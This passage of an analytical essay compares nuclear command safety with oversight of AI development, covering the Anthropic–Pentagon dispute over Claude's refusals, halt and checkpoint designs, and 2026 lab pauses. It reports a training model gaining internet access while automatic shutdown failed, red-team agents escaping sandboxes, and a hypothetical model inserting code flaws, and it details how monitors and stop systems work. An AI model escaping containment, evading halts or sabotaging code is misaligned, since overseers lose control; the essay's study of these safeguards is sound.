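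The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The San Francisco injunction against one designation remained in force after the September ruling, but the other designation still excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work.

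### The case for the armed force

A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority worried that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

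Even rare wrongful refusals add up over a large operation. If an operation needs 500 answers from a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wrongful refusal, the chance of at least one is about 39%. The military can prepare for some failures, but it cannot easily prepare for those that depend on how a supplier's safety training affects the model's response to an unfamiliar situation.

The Pentagon also objected to the supplier's role. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company that can refuse two uses today may refuse a third next year, when the military depends on it more. Congress and the courts already set limits on military force, and voters can remove the president, but nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer's *AFPI Responds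 to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty in a critical system. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, but the argument does not depend on his politics. The Air Force made a similar argument when it removed Harold Hering from missile training.

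### The case for the developer

A developer knows things about its model that a buyer doesn't, including how it fails. A manufacturer that says its crane can lift ten tonnes is stating a limit of the crane rather than vetoing heavier loads, and Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons was of the same kind. If Claude can't tell combatants from civilians reliably enough, a contract that permits the use won't make it more reliable, and the people harmed by its mistakes will have had no say in the contract.

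The objection to surveillance is different, because Claude may do it too well. Anthropic based this objection on a moral judgment and on the claim that the law lagged behind the technology, which makes its position closer to the veto that the Pentagon complained about. Still, a supplier that believes its product will help violate people's rights has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, as a chemical company might refuse to sell drugs for executions.

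Stating limits in advance also undermines the always requirement less than a surprise refusal would. The Pentagon knew about both exclusions and could have used other tools for those tasks. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its military terms, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or access the model after the Pentagon deployed it. She traced earlier refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

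The majority answered that the training itself was the problem, because restrictions built into the model keep working even when Anthropic has no access to it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* identifies this as part of the holding. This is fair about Claude, but it applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse anything. An "all lawful uses" clause would not stop a model from refusing a lawful request by mistake. To reduce that risk, the Pentagon would have to test the exact version it planned to use and, if necessary, have the supplier retrain it.

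Much of the disagreement would disappear if the armed force could decline to buy a tool with exclusions it disliked, and the developer could decline to sell one without them. The Pentagon did roughly this when it excluded Anthropic from its own systems. Trying to stop defense contractors from doing any business with the company, or compelling it to supply Claude, went much further, because either measure would deter most suppliers from refusing.

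### When there is no other supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, but a government that depended on a dominant developer would not have that choice. If the developer's systems were well ahead of all others, its refusal to supply them for some use could decide whether the country had an adequate defense, and the complaint about a private veto would be much more serious. The government would also have a stronger reason to compel the developer, and doing so would remove one of the few parties able to refuse a reckless leader.

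The two sides could avoid some of this by agreeing on the exclusions in advance. A contract could list what the model will not do, and the developer could demonstrate in tests that the model refuses those tasks and does the others. The military would then know which jobs need a different tool or a human. The list would not cover uses that nobody foresaw, so the contract should also specify who decides those cases and how quickly.

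Congress could also write the most important exclusions into law. If it banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for example, an order to do so would be unlawful instead of merely unwise. Officers would have a duty to refuse the order in clear cases, a law-following AI system could refuse it too, and "all lawful uses" would no longer cover it. Legislation is slow and may never pass, but it would leave the decision with elected representatives instead of a chief executive or a defense secretary.

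## Recallable steps and the power to stop

A person can refuse an order only after a leader has given it. Leaders can also make the order itself less final by dividing it into steps, acting early on those they can undo and requiring the strictest approval for the one they can't.

### Bombers that turned back by default

In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers toward their targets as soon as it received a serious warning of attack. The crews would fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a further order to attack. Taking off early would protect the bombers from being destroyed on the ground without committing the president to war. The command called this procedure "positive control", but in Narang's terms the rule about turning back is negative control, because it serves the never requirement.

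The procedure's safety depended on what crews were told to do if they heard nothing. Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and each independently has a 1% chance of missing a radio message. If crews had orders to attack unless recalled, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would miss the recall and attack. Under the actual rule, a bomber that missed a message would fly home. In a real war, about one bomber in 100 would miss the attack order, which a large force could tolerate.

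The early step still had drawbacks. Armed bombers could crash, as two did on airborne alert flights, one over Spain in 1966 and one in Greenland in 1968. The other side could also see them coming, and in 1958 the Soviet Union complained about the flights to the UN Security Council. Bombers that had turned back needed fuel and rested crews before they could go again, so an enemy able to cause false alarms could have worn the force down.

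### Missiles and de-alerting

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The United States and Russia keep many of theirs ready to launch within minutes, so an irreversible launch can come very soon after a warning. Under Winnefeld's delayed response, the president could cancel his order, but only until the missiles left.

De-alerting a weapon means making a reversible physical change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, so that the weapon takes longer to launch. Under one version, crews would need 24 hours to make a weapon ready again, so a president could not launch it in response to a warning that proved false an hour later. Governments can also de-alert weapons faster than they can negotiate and carry out a disarmament treaty. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev took their strategic bombers off alert and put the bombers' nuclear weapons into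 storage.

Opponents worry about what would happen in a crisis. If one side needs 12 hours to restore its missiles and the other needs 24, only the faster side's missiles would be ready for half a day. Each side would want to start first, and each could mistake the other's precaution for preparation to attack. Verification is also difficult because inspectors can watch a silo, but they can't watch a missile submarine without knowing its location, which must stay secret for the submarine to be useful.

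The race to put missiles back on alert matters less if both sides have submarines that can retaliate whatever happens on land, because the faster side then gains little from its half-day lead. De-alerting land-based missiles therefore makes more sense for a country with submarines at sea than for one with only a few exposed missiles.

### Which steps an AI developer can undo

An AI developer can divide its work into more steps than a bomber force can, but it can only partly undo some of them.

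| Step | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | It can stop the run and return to an earlier saved version | Lost computing time, and anything the model did outside the training environment |
| Deploying it internally | It can withdraw access | Secrets the model has passed on, and damage nobody has noticed |
| Giving it internet access or other permissions | It can remove them | Messages sent and systems entered |
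| Deploying it publicly on the developer's own servers | It can switch the model off | What users have already done with its answers |
| Releasing the weights | Almost nothing | Every copy in other hands |

Releasing weights is the step most like launching a missile. A training run is much more like a bomber flight, provided the model can't reach anything outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach for now is to train the company's most advanced models without live internet access. This makes a run easier to undo, because stopping it should also end its effects.

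Internal deployment is harder to classify. OpenAI has described giving staff limited access to a model, pausing when problems emerged and then restoring limited access. In a statement quoted by IT Brief UK, the company argued that "deployment reveals behaviors" that earlier evaluations miss. This is a good reason to deploy internally early and on a small scale, but the approach works only if staff notice problems soon. If a model makes 1,000 code changes a day and someone discovers after two weeks that it has been inserting flaws, staff have 14,000 changes to check, which would take one engineer more than a working year at ten minutes each.

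A developer can therefore let staff quickly approve small training runs and limited internal trials, as long as someone monitors the work and can stop it. It should require the strictest approval for releasing weights and for any new permission that would let a model do lasting harm before anyone could react.

### A design that makes stopping easier than continuing

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies this idea to a single American project, under direct government control, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

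In her design, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can halt a training run:

1. The employee tells a designated point of contact, who is the only other person needed to carry out the halt. More senior staff rotate through this post, and they stay away from the model while on duty so that it can't manipulate them.
2. Within about an hour, the employee gives reasons to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams.
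3. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
4. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt.

The president could also order a halt at any time. The order would go through the same point of contact, because a data center cut off from outside networks for security can't have a remote off switch.

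Continuing takes much more agreement than stopping. The board must approve each new stage by a supermajority, based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training, after it, before internal deployment, and before the model gets more access to systems, data or computing power. A simple majority could settle reversible matters such as new reporting rules, but resuming training after a pause would need a supermajority.

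Under this design, the president could stop a training run but could not start or resume one alone. This is the reverse of sole authority over nuclear weapons, and it gives some protection against a reckless leader. The protection depends on the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts with binding legal authority from Congress. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Its members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. She would limit the AI board to technical safety so that it does not gain control over how the government uses AI against its rivals.

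Supermajority rules also make it harder to approve safe projects. If four of a board's five members must approve a proposal, and each member independently rejects a sound one 10% of the time, the board blocks about 8% of sound proposals. A safe model that has to pass four such board votes would fail at least one about 29% of the time.

Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If the research goes slowly, a project that followed her rule might have to stop for years, and its leaders would face great pressure to accept a weaker standard.

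### What mistaken halts cost

A stop order has its own always and never requirements. It must always work when an authorized person gives it, and it should never be given by mistake. Giving many people the power to stop makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

If each of 500 staff has a 0.1% chance per month of halting a run by mistake, and they act independently, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The project would have about six mistaken halts a year.

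Whether mistaken halts are acceptable depends mostly on how long each one lasts. Stopping 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each costs $200,000 an hour, so six one-hour halts a year would cost $1.2 million. That is worth paying if the power to halt prevents a $10 billion disaster even once in 8,000 years. But if each mistaken halt lasted two weeks, the project would lose about 12 weeks and $400 million a year. Requiring senior approval for longer halts therefore makes it affordable to give many people the power to stop a run. It also limits sabotage, because a spy who halts a run on the pretext of safety can delay it only an hour or so before having to justify the halt.

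Toyota already accepts this drawback by letting anyone on a production line stop the line over a suspected threat to quality or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this practice as a precedent, along with construction rules that let workers stop dangerous work.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. If releasing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and each of ten people able to release them has an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing that it would do more good than harm, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake.

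The curse applies to stopping as well. Even if a run is safe, somebody among 500 employees will probably misread a test result sooner or later. Colleagues can correct a mistaken halt but not a mistaken release, so it makes sense to let anyone stop a run briefly but require more than one person to release the weights.

One remedy for the curse is for each person to give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. This works badly for emergency halts, because an employee who sees a danger might keep quiet when 499 colleagues have raised no alarm, even though most of them may not have looked for it. It works better for decisions about a longer halt, when people have had time to compare evidence. Even then, requiring a supermajority to resume brings back some of the curse, because the two most pessimistic members of the five-member board could keep a safe run stopped.

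### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave two reasons for its first pause: the July attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might have a critical level of cyber capability. It stopped different kinds of work for different periods:

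- Immediately after the attack, it paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that hold ended on 28 August.

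OpenAI did not say which person or committee had made the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations.

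OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the failed shutdown also caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause activity that set off its most serious alerts unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This run went on for five times that long. The people who should have stopped it were too slow,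 although the obvious worry about wide stop powers is that they will lead to mistaken halts.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-enabled use of its most capable models. It promised to resume only after confirming its fix and testing its defences further. It also decided to abandon the run involved and start a new one.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. Some agents escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the flaws affecting its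 production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI apparently set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself when it had met them.

A stricter rule might have kept training stopped for much longer. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI resumed training three days later. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, it would have had to wait until a board accepted a full safety case.

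Such a vote might not have prevented the September incident. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and a board that relied on the same assumption could have approved the run unanimously. Someone also has to test a safety case's assumptions, as OpenAI's agents did during the pause.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may oversee them. These checks are weaker than hers, which require an outside board to approve every stage.

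The company has also tried to make stopping more reliable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing output, and a second model that monitors training can trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, models stop because, like the bomber crews, they need a signal to continue.

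A two-week pause uses up about 2% of a two-year lead but nearly a quarter of a two-month lead, so a dominant developer has less excuse to resume before outsiders have checked its fixes.

### When a halt is itself dangerous

OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A developer that depends on AI in this way could not stop all its models during an attack without switching off its defences. An intruder might deliberately cause a halt by faking an alert or disabling the system that gives models permission to run. Stopping when that system fails is a sensible default for a training run, but a poor one for a model that is keeping an intruder out.

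The right response to the same alert can therefore change during an attack. Suppose a monitor flags a defensive model and there is a 10% chance that the model is malfunctioning. If the developer is under attack, halting the model is better only if a malfunctioning model would do more than nine times as much harm as a gap in the defences. In quiet periods, a short gap does very little harm, so a 10% chance is more than enough reason to halt.

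A developer should run its defensive models under a separate stop system. Any technical employee could still halt training or an internal trial, but only the security officer on duty could halt the defensive models, after switching to an older model or simple automatic rules. Staff should also work out beforehand when a model can safely stop. Halting it halfway through changing a network's access rules may leave the network more exposed than before.

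A defensive model that acts on other people's machines should still stop if it loses contact with its operators, because nobody could call it back.

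## How well the nuclear system met both requirements

No nuclear weapon is known to have detonated by accident or without authorization since the first ones entered service in 1945. This absence of disasters is most of the evidence that the system met the "never" requirement. The "always" requirement has no comparable record because no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the evidence for it comes from tests of separate parts. Most public information about either requirement concerns American weapons.

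### Which barriers failed and which held

Wolfgang (2012), an engineer at Sandia, counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. In many of the early accidents, a nuclear explosion was impossible because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the bomb until shortly before they meant to use it. Weaver, also a Sandia engineer, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that designers began sealing the core inside the bomb in the late 1950s. Sealed weapons were quicker to use, but only switches and sensors could now prevent an accident from causing a nuclear detonation.

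| Event | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961: a bomber breaks up over North Carolina and drops two hydrogen bombs | The aircraft, and three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb | One switch, still set to "safe" |
| Palomares, 1966: a bomber with four bombs collides with its refuelling tanker over Spain | The conventional explosive in two bombs, which went off and scattered plutonium | The design of the nuclear core, which kept those blasts from becoming nuclear |
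| False warning, November 1979: American screens show a large Soviet missile attack | The separation between test data and the live warning computers | Officers' checks with the satellites and radars |
| False warnings, June 1980: screens show incoming missiles, in numbers that keep changing | A computer chip in the communications equipment | The same checks |
| Damascus, September 1980: a Titan II missile explodes in its silo in Arkansas | The handling of a tool, and the missile's fuel tank | The warhead, which crews recovered intact |
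| Minot, 2007: a bomber carries six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without its crew knowing | Record-keeping and several required inspections | The warheads' own safety devices, and a ground crew that finally noticed |

Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, reviewed the Goldsboro crash in 1969. Weaver quotes his conclusion that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Jones added that people had found the same kind of switch turned on in other aircraft, because of faulty wiring or human error. A colleague later put the number of such incidents at about thirty. The break-up and fall of the aircraft damaged or activated all three of the other mechanisms, so this was a common-cause failure.

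At Palomares the never requirement held in the sense that there was no nuclear explosion, but the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. As late as 1990 the country had no numerical safety standard for scattering plutonium. At Damascus a repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and bounced into the missile. Fuel vapour exploded eight and a half hours later, killing one person and seriously injuring others.

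The false warnings tested a different part of the system. In 1979 a false warning led fighters and the president's emergency command plane to take off, without the president aboard. If he had believed the warning and ordered retaliation, the order would have been valid and every lock would have opened. The "zero" in the accident record is little evidence of safety from this danger, because avoiding it depended on people doubting their screens, as Petrov did in 1983. After the 1979 incident the Air Force moved software testing to a separate site, a sensible repair that could not prevent the 1980 warnings, which had another cause.

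The Minot incident shows that a control can be bypassed unintentionally. The two-person rule and armed guards protect only weapons that people know are nuclear. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the Minot weapons were nuclear, so neither safeguard was applied.

### The standard of 1968

For years, officials put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million without saying what the million referred to. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one would detonate was about 1%.

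Early estimates varied widely. Weaver recounts a 1950s Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. A second study estimated that, with weapons loaded onto aircraft, the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off within a decade was one in five, and that an atomic bomb was certain to go off in that time.

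Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military to the Atomic Energy Commission, fixed the units in a letter of 14 March 1968. His limits apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, and cover premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components:

- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed one in a billion per warhead *lifetime*.
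- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead *exposure or accident*.

A companion rule covers blasts like those at Palomares. If the conventional explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The one-in-a-million figure is the risk once an accident has happened, though people often quote it as a yearly risk. If 100 warheads went through accidents, the standard would allow a total risk of about one in 10,000.

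### Strong links and weak links

Nobody can confirm a one-in-a-million failure rate by testing parts until one fails. Wolfgang points out that this would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Engineers couldn't work out the rate from past accidents either, because there had been too few and no two were alike. When Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components, they found that some of their basic assumptions about how the components would behave were wrong.

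They decided to build weapons that would respond predictably even to an accident nobody had foreseen. The resulting design, which Sandia developed by 1972, works as follows:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation and keeps stray energy away from them.
2. Strong links, the two dissimilar safety switches that guard modern weapons, close the openings in the barrier. They are built to withstand an accident, and to stay in the safe position if it does break them.
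3. Weak links are parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail early in an accident. In a fire, a weak link should stop working for good before the heat can breach the barrier or a strong link.

Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel around it does.

A weak link makes the weapon "fail impotent," in Feaver's phrase. Turning the weapon into a dud would normally violate the always requirement, but a weak link does so only in conditions where nobody expects the weapon to remain fully reliable or would want to use it. The design therefore eases the conflict between always and never more than an ordinary lock does.

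The calculated failure rates are less certain than the principle of using independent safeguards. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report for the House Armed Services Committee, say that tests and analysis support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for a single strong link. Two independent links would then have a combined failure rate of one in a million. If both shared a flaw that showed up in one accident in 100,000, the combined rate would be about 11 times the limit. Weaver accepts that independence gets harder to achieve as weapons become more complex. Drell and his colleagues thought it "physically impossible" to confirm the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion figures for every contingency.

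### How long the older weapons stayed

The first weapons with the new design entered service in 1977. By 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, only 52% of the stockpile had it. The rest did not meet the standard and had yet to be retired or modernized.

Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and began pushing for the government to refit or retire the older weapons. Some of his own managers opposed him, partly because a refit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. The armed forces were also reluctant, and refitting the weapons was expensive.

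The worst case was a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, which bombers carried on alert. Drell and colleagues report that people had raised concerns about it repeatedly since 1974, including that a fire on a parked bomber might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Air Force took the missile off the alert bombers only in June 1990, after the concerns had become public.

The panel also found that newer computer models, which simulated explosions in three dimensions instead of two, showed a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation in some warheads than experts had believed. Those warheads had been in service for years without such a detonation.

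### When a safety device disabled the weapon

The clearest known failure of the "always" requirement came from a safety device meant to serve "never". The W47 was the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its designers at the Livermore laboratory had not made the nuclear core safe against a one-point explosion before a moratorium stopped nuclear testing in 1958, so they added a mechanical safety device. Corrosion later kept the device from completing its arming operation in many of the warheads inspectors sampled. Livermore tried for about four years to repair the device and eventually had to replace the core with one that did not need it.

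The share of the stockpile affected is uncertain. Livermore described it as "a large fraction" that rose with age. Popular histories give a figure of 75%, but its origin is harder to trace, so Livermore's vaguer description is better evidence.

Each submarine carried 16 missiles. Even at the higher figure, with three quarters of the warheads duds, an average of four would still have worked. If the failures were independent, the chance that none worked would have been about 1%. Warheads of the same age probably corroded together, so the real chance was higher. Still, a force can meet the always requirement fairly well with many broken weapons, while a single accidental or unauthorized detonation violates the never requirement.

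Deterrence may not have suffered, since it depends on what an adversary believes, and there is no sign that Soviet leaders knew about the corrosion. But the W47 supports part of the military's complaint that safety devices make weapons less reliable, which the Army raised in the late 1950s when Sandia's engineers proposed an extra safety sensor for missile warheads. The eventual repair also supports the engineers, because making the core safe by itself improved both safety and reliability.

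Other designs had faults that only a nuclear test revealed. One cruise missile warhead was about to enter service when a test at low temperature produced a small fraction of the expected yield. In the 1980s, opponents of a nuclear test ban cited such cases to argue that the stockpile would decay without testing. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* reviewed 14 of the designs they cited and concluded that high confidence in the existing weapons was justified. The two positions are compatible for weapons whose faults the laboratories had already found and fixed. This evidence covers only the warheads, since no test has included the whole sequence from a real presidential order to a real attack.

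### What eighty years without a detonation can show

Suppose the chance of an accidental or unauthorized detonation is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The chance of 80 clean years is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

At 95% confidence, the record rules out only constant yearly risks above about 3.7%. This is a weak result, because a 3.7% yearly risk would mean a 31% chance of a detonation in the next ten years. The record is consistent with a risk of one in a billion, but also with the 1950s estimate of a one in five chance of a detonation per decade, which would leave a 17% chance of eight decades in a row without one.

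The bound looks stronger than it is because it assumes a constant risk, and years when different weapons were in service are weak evidence about today's weapons. From about 1958 to 1968, bombers flew on alert with sealed weapons, which they no longer do. Taken alone, those ten clean years rule out only yearly risks above 26%. The 36 years since 1990, when the safer designs became the majority, rule out yearly risks above 8%.

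If a false warning had led to all-out war, there might be few people left to estimate the risk from the historical record, so those who do estimate it will tend to find a clean record whatever the risk was. This bias is much smaller for a single accidental explosion, which would have left plenty of witnesses.

Near-misses add information because single barriers fail far more often than whole systems. If a weapon has two independent barriers, each of which fails in one accident in 1,000, there is only a 6% chance that any barrier fails over 32 single-weapon accidents. Even one failed barrier would therefore be a reason to doubt the design figures. At Goldsboro, three out of four failed in a single crash. A count of detonations would have missed this evidence that the safety estimates were wrong, because the bomb did not detonate.

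But a near-miss alone doesn't show how large the risk was. The chance of disaster at Goldsboro was 2% if the last switch would have been on in one such crash out of 50, but 0.01% if it would have been on in one out of 10,000. People who agree on everything that happened that night can therefore still disagree about the risk by a factor of 200. The number of reported near-misses also depends on how open an air force is about its accidents, so one that hides them will look safer than one that publishes them.

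### Design or luck

Weaver attributes safety to design, at least for modern weapons. Their safety features are passive, so they need neither power nor a human decision during an accident. At a 2012 workshop he cites, most participants worried more about costs, cyber security and command and control than about warhead safety. One participant said warhead safety "is not something I lose sleep over".

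*Nuclear Weapons Safety* goes further and argues that upgrades to the weapons buy far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. It notes that nobody is known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, with the possible exception of cleanup crews. This again infers low risk from zero events. Because the upgrades are meant to prevent a rare accident that could kill a great many people, the lack of past injuries is a weaker argument against them than it would be against spending to prevent frequent small accidents.

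Modern design also doesn't explain most of the record. Of the 32 accidents, 31 happened by the end of 1968, before Sandia had developed the strong link and weak link system, and the Damascus warhead was an older type without it. Accidents became rare largely because bombers stopped flying with weapons on board. The government cancelled the airborne alert the day after a bomber crashed in Greenland in January 1968. As a result, accidents have rarely tested the newer designs.

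In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the older record to compare two theories, one holding that good organizations can run dangerous technology safely and the other that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever people do. He found more support for the second. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which was meant to make the weapons safer. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered the launch signal instead, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame kept organizations from learning from such events.

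In *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser gives the people who ran the controls a good deal of credit. But he points out that the United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and that if one had been stolen or had detonated, the success rate would still have been above 99.99%, which would be excellent for most machines but not for nuclear weapons. His account of the Damascus accident also shows how much depended on things nobody had planned.

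The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas objects to the lessons people draw from surviving nuclear close calls. He treats an outcome as lucky if the controls did not produce it, for example because they failed or someone departed from procedure. If historians count such cases as successful control, each narrow escape makes the system look more reliable than it is.

Defenders of the system can reply that luck alone is unlikely to explain why none of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident had carried a 10% chance of one, the chance of avoiding an explosion in all 32 would have been about 3%. This is a fair argument against the most extreme version of the luck thesis, but it overstates the evidence because the core was missing in many of the early accidents. A 2% chance per accident, which is 20,000 times the limit Walske set, would still have left better than even odds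 of no explosion.

Both design and luck prevented a nuclear detonation at Goldsboro. Engineers had built the last switch into the bomb, and it worked, but it was at least partly luck that the switch was off, because others like it had been found on. The luck thesis is therefore more convincing for the weapons of the 1960s than the official assurances of the time. The engineers have the better argument about today's warheads, although it rests more on analysis and tests than on experience.

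### Reading an AI developer's record

An AI developer will have a much shorter record. Five years without a catastrophe rule out only constant yearly risks above 45%. Even that overstates what the record shows about the next year, because each new model is more capable than the last, which makes past years a poor guide.

The developer can learn more from each incident by recording which barriers failed and which held, not just whether the incident was contained. OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 was contained, but both the isolation from the internet and the automatic shutdown failed. The first thing to find out is whether the two failures had a common cause.

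OpenAI's Control Room resembles a weak link, because models stop when it fails. On a defensive model, such a device could keep the model from working when it is needed, as happened with the W47 warhead, so the developer should regularly test whether the model still works with the device in place. Rules for handling model weights protect only the files that somebody has labelled as weights. Staff should therefore also search for copies where there are supposed to be none, a simpler check suggested by the Minot incident.

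## Does the nuclear example support trusting a single AI leader?

Rehman (2025), in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that experts and officials regularly compare nuclear weapons with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. The comparison can support an argument for trusting one developer with a commanding lead:

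1. Nuclear command shows that one authority can be both decisive and restrained.
2. It managed this through features that others can copy, such as locks, paired crews and tested procedures.
3. A dominant AI developer faces decisions of the same kind.
4. A developer with a secure lead is better placed to adopt those features than rivals in a race.

Therefore, the world can trust a single AI leader to act when it has to and never recklessly.

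This version of the argument combines claims made by different people, some of whom would reject its conclusion. Kos and Gibbons find that responsibility for nuclear weapons usually sobered presidents, which is close to the claim about nuclear restraint. Sastry and colleagues propose a lock for AI chips modelled on the permissive action link (PAL) used on nuclear weapons, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board modelled on a nuclear oversight body, but neither argues that such features would make a leader trustworthy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology but opposes any bid for a monopoly.

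The claim about a secure lead has the most advocates. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged the government to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) finds similar ideas in the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and in a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Supporters often add that a lead would leave time for safety work.

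Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a single leader can be safer than rivals racing each other and still be dangerous. The argument also uses "restrained" in two senses. Nuclear command has kept people from using the weapons without authorization, but a trustworthy AI leader would also have to avoid giving reckless orders. Supporters could argue instead that a single leader is the least bad option. This weaker conclusion is more reasonable, although most of the objections to the premises also apply to it.

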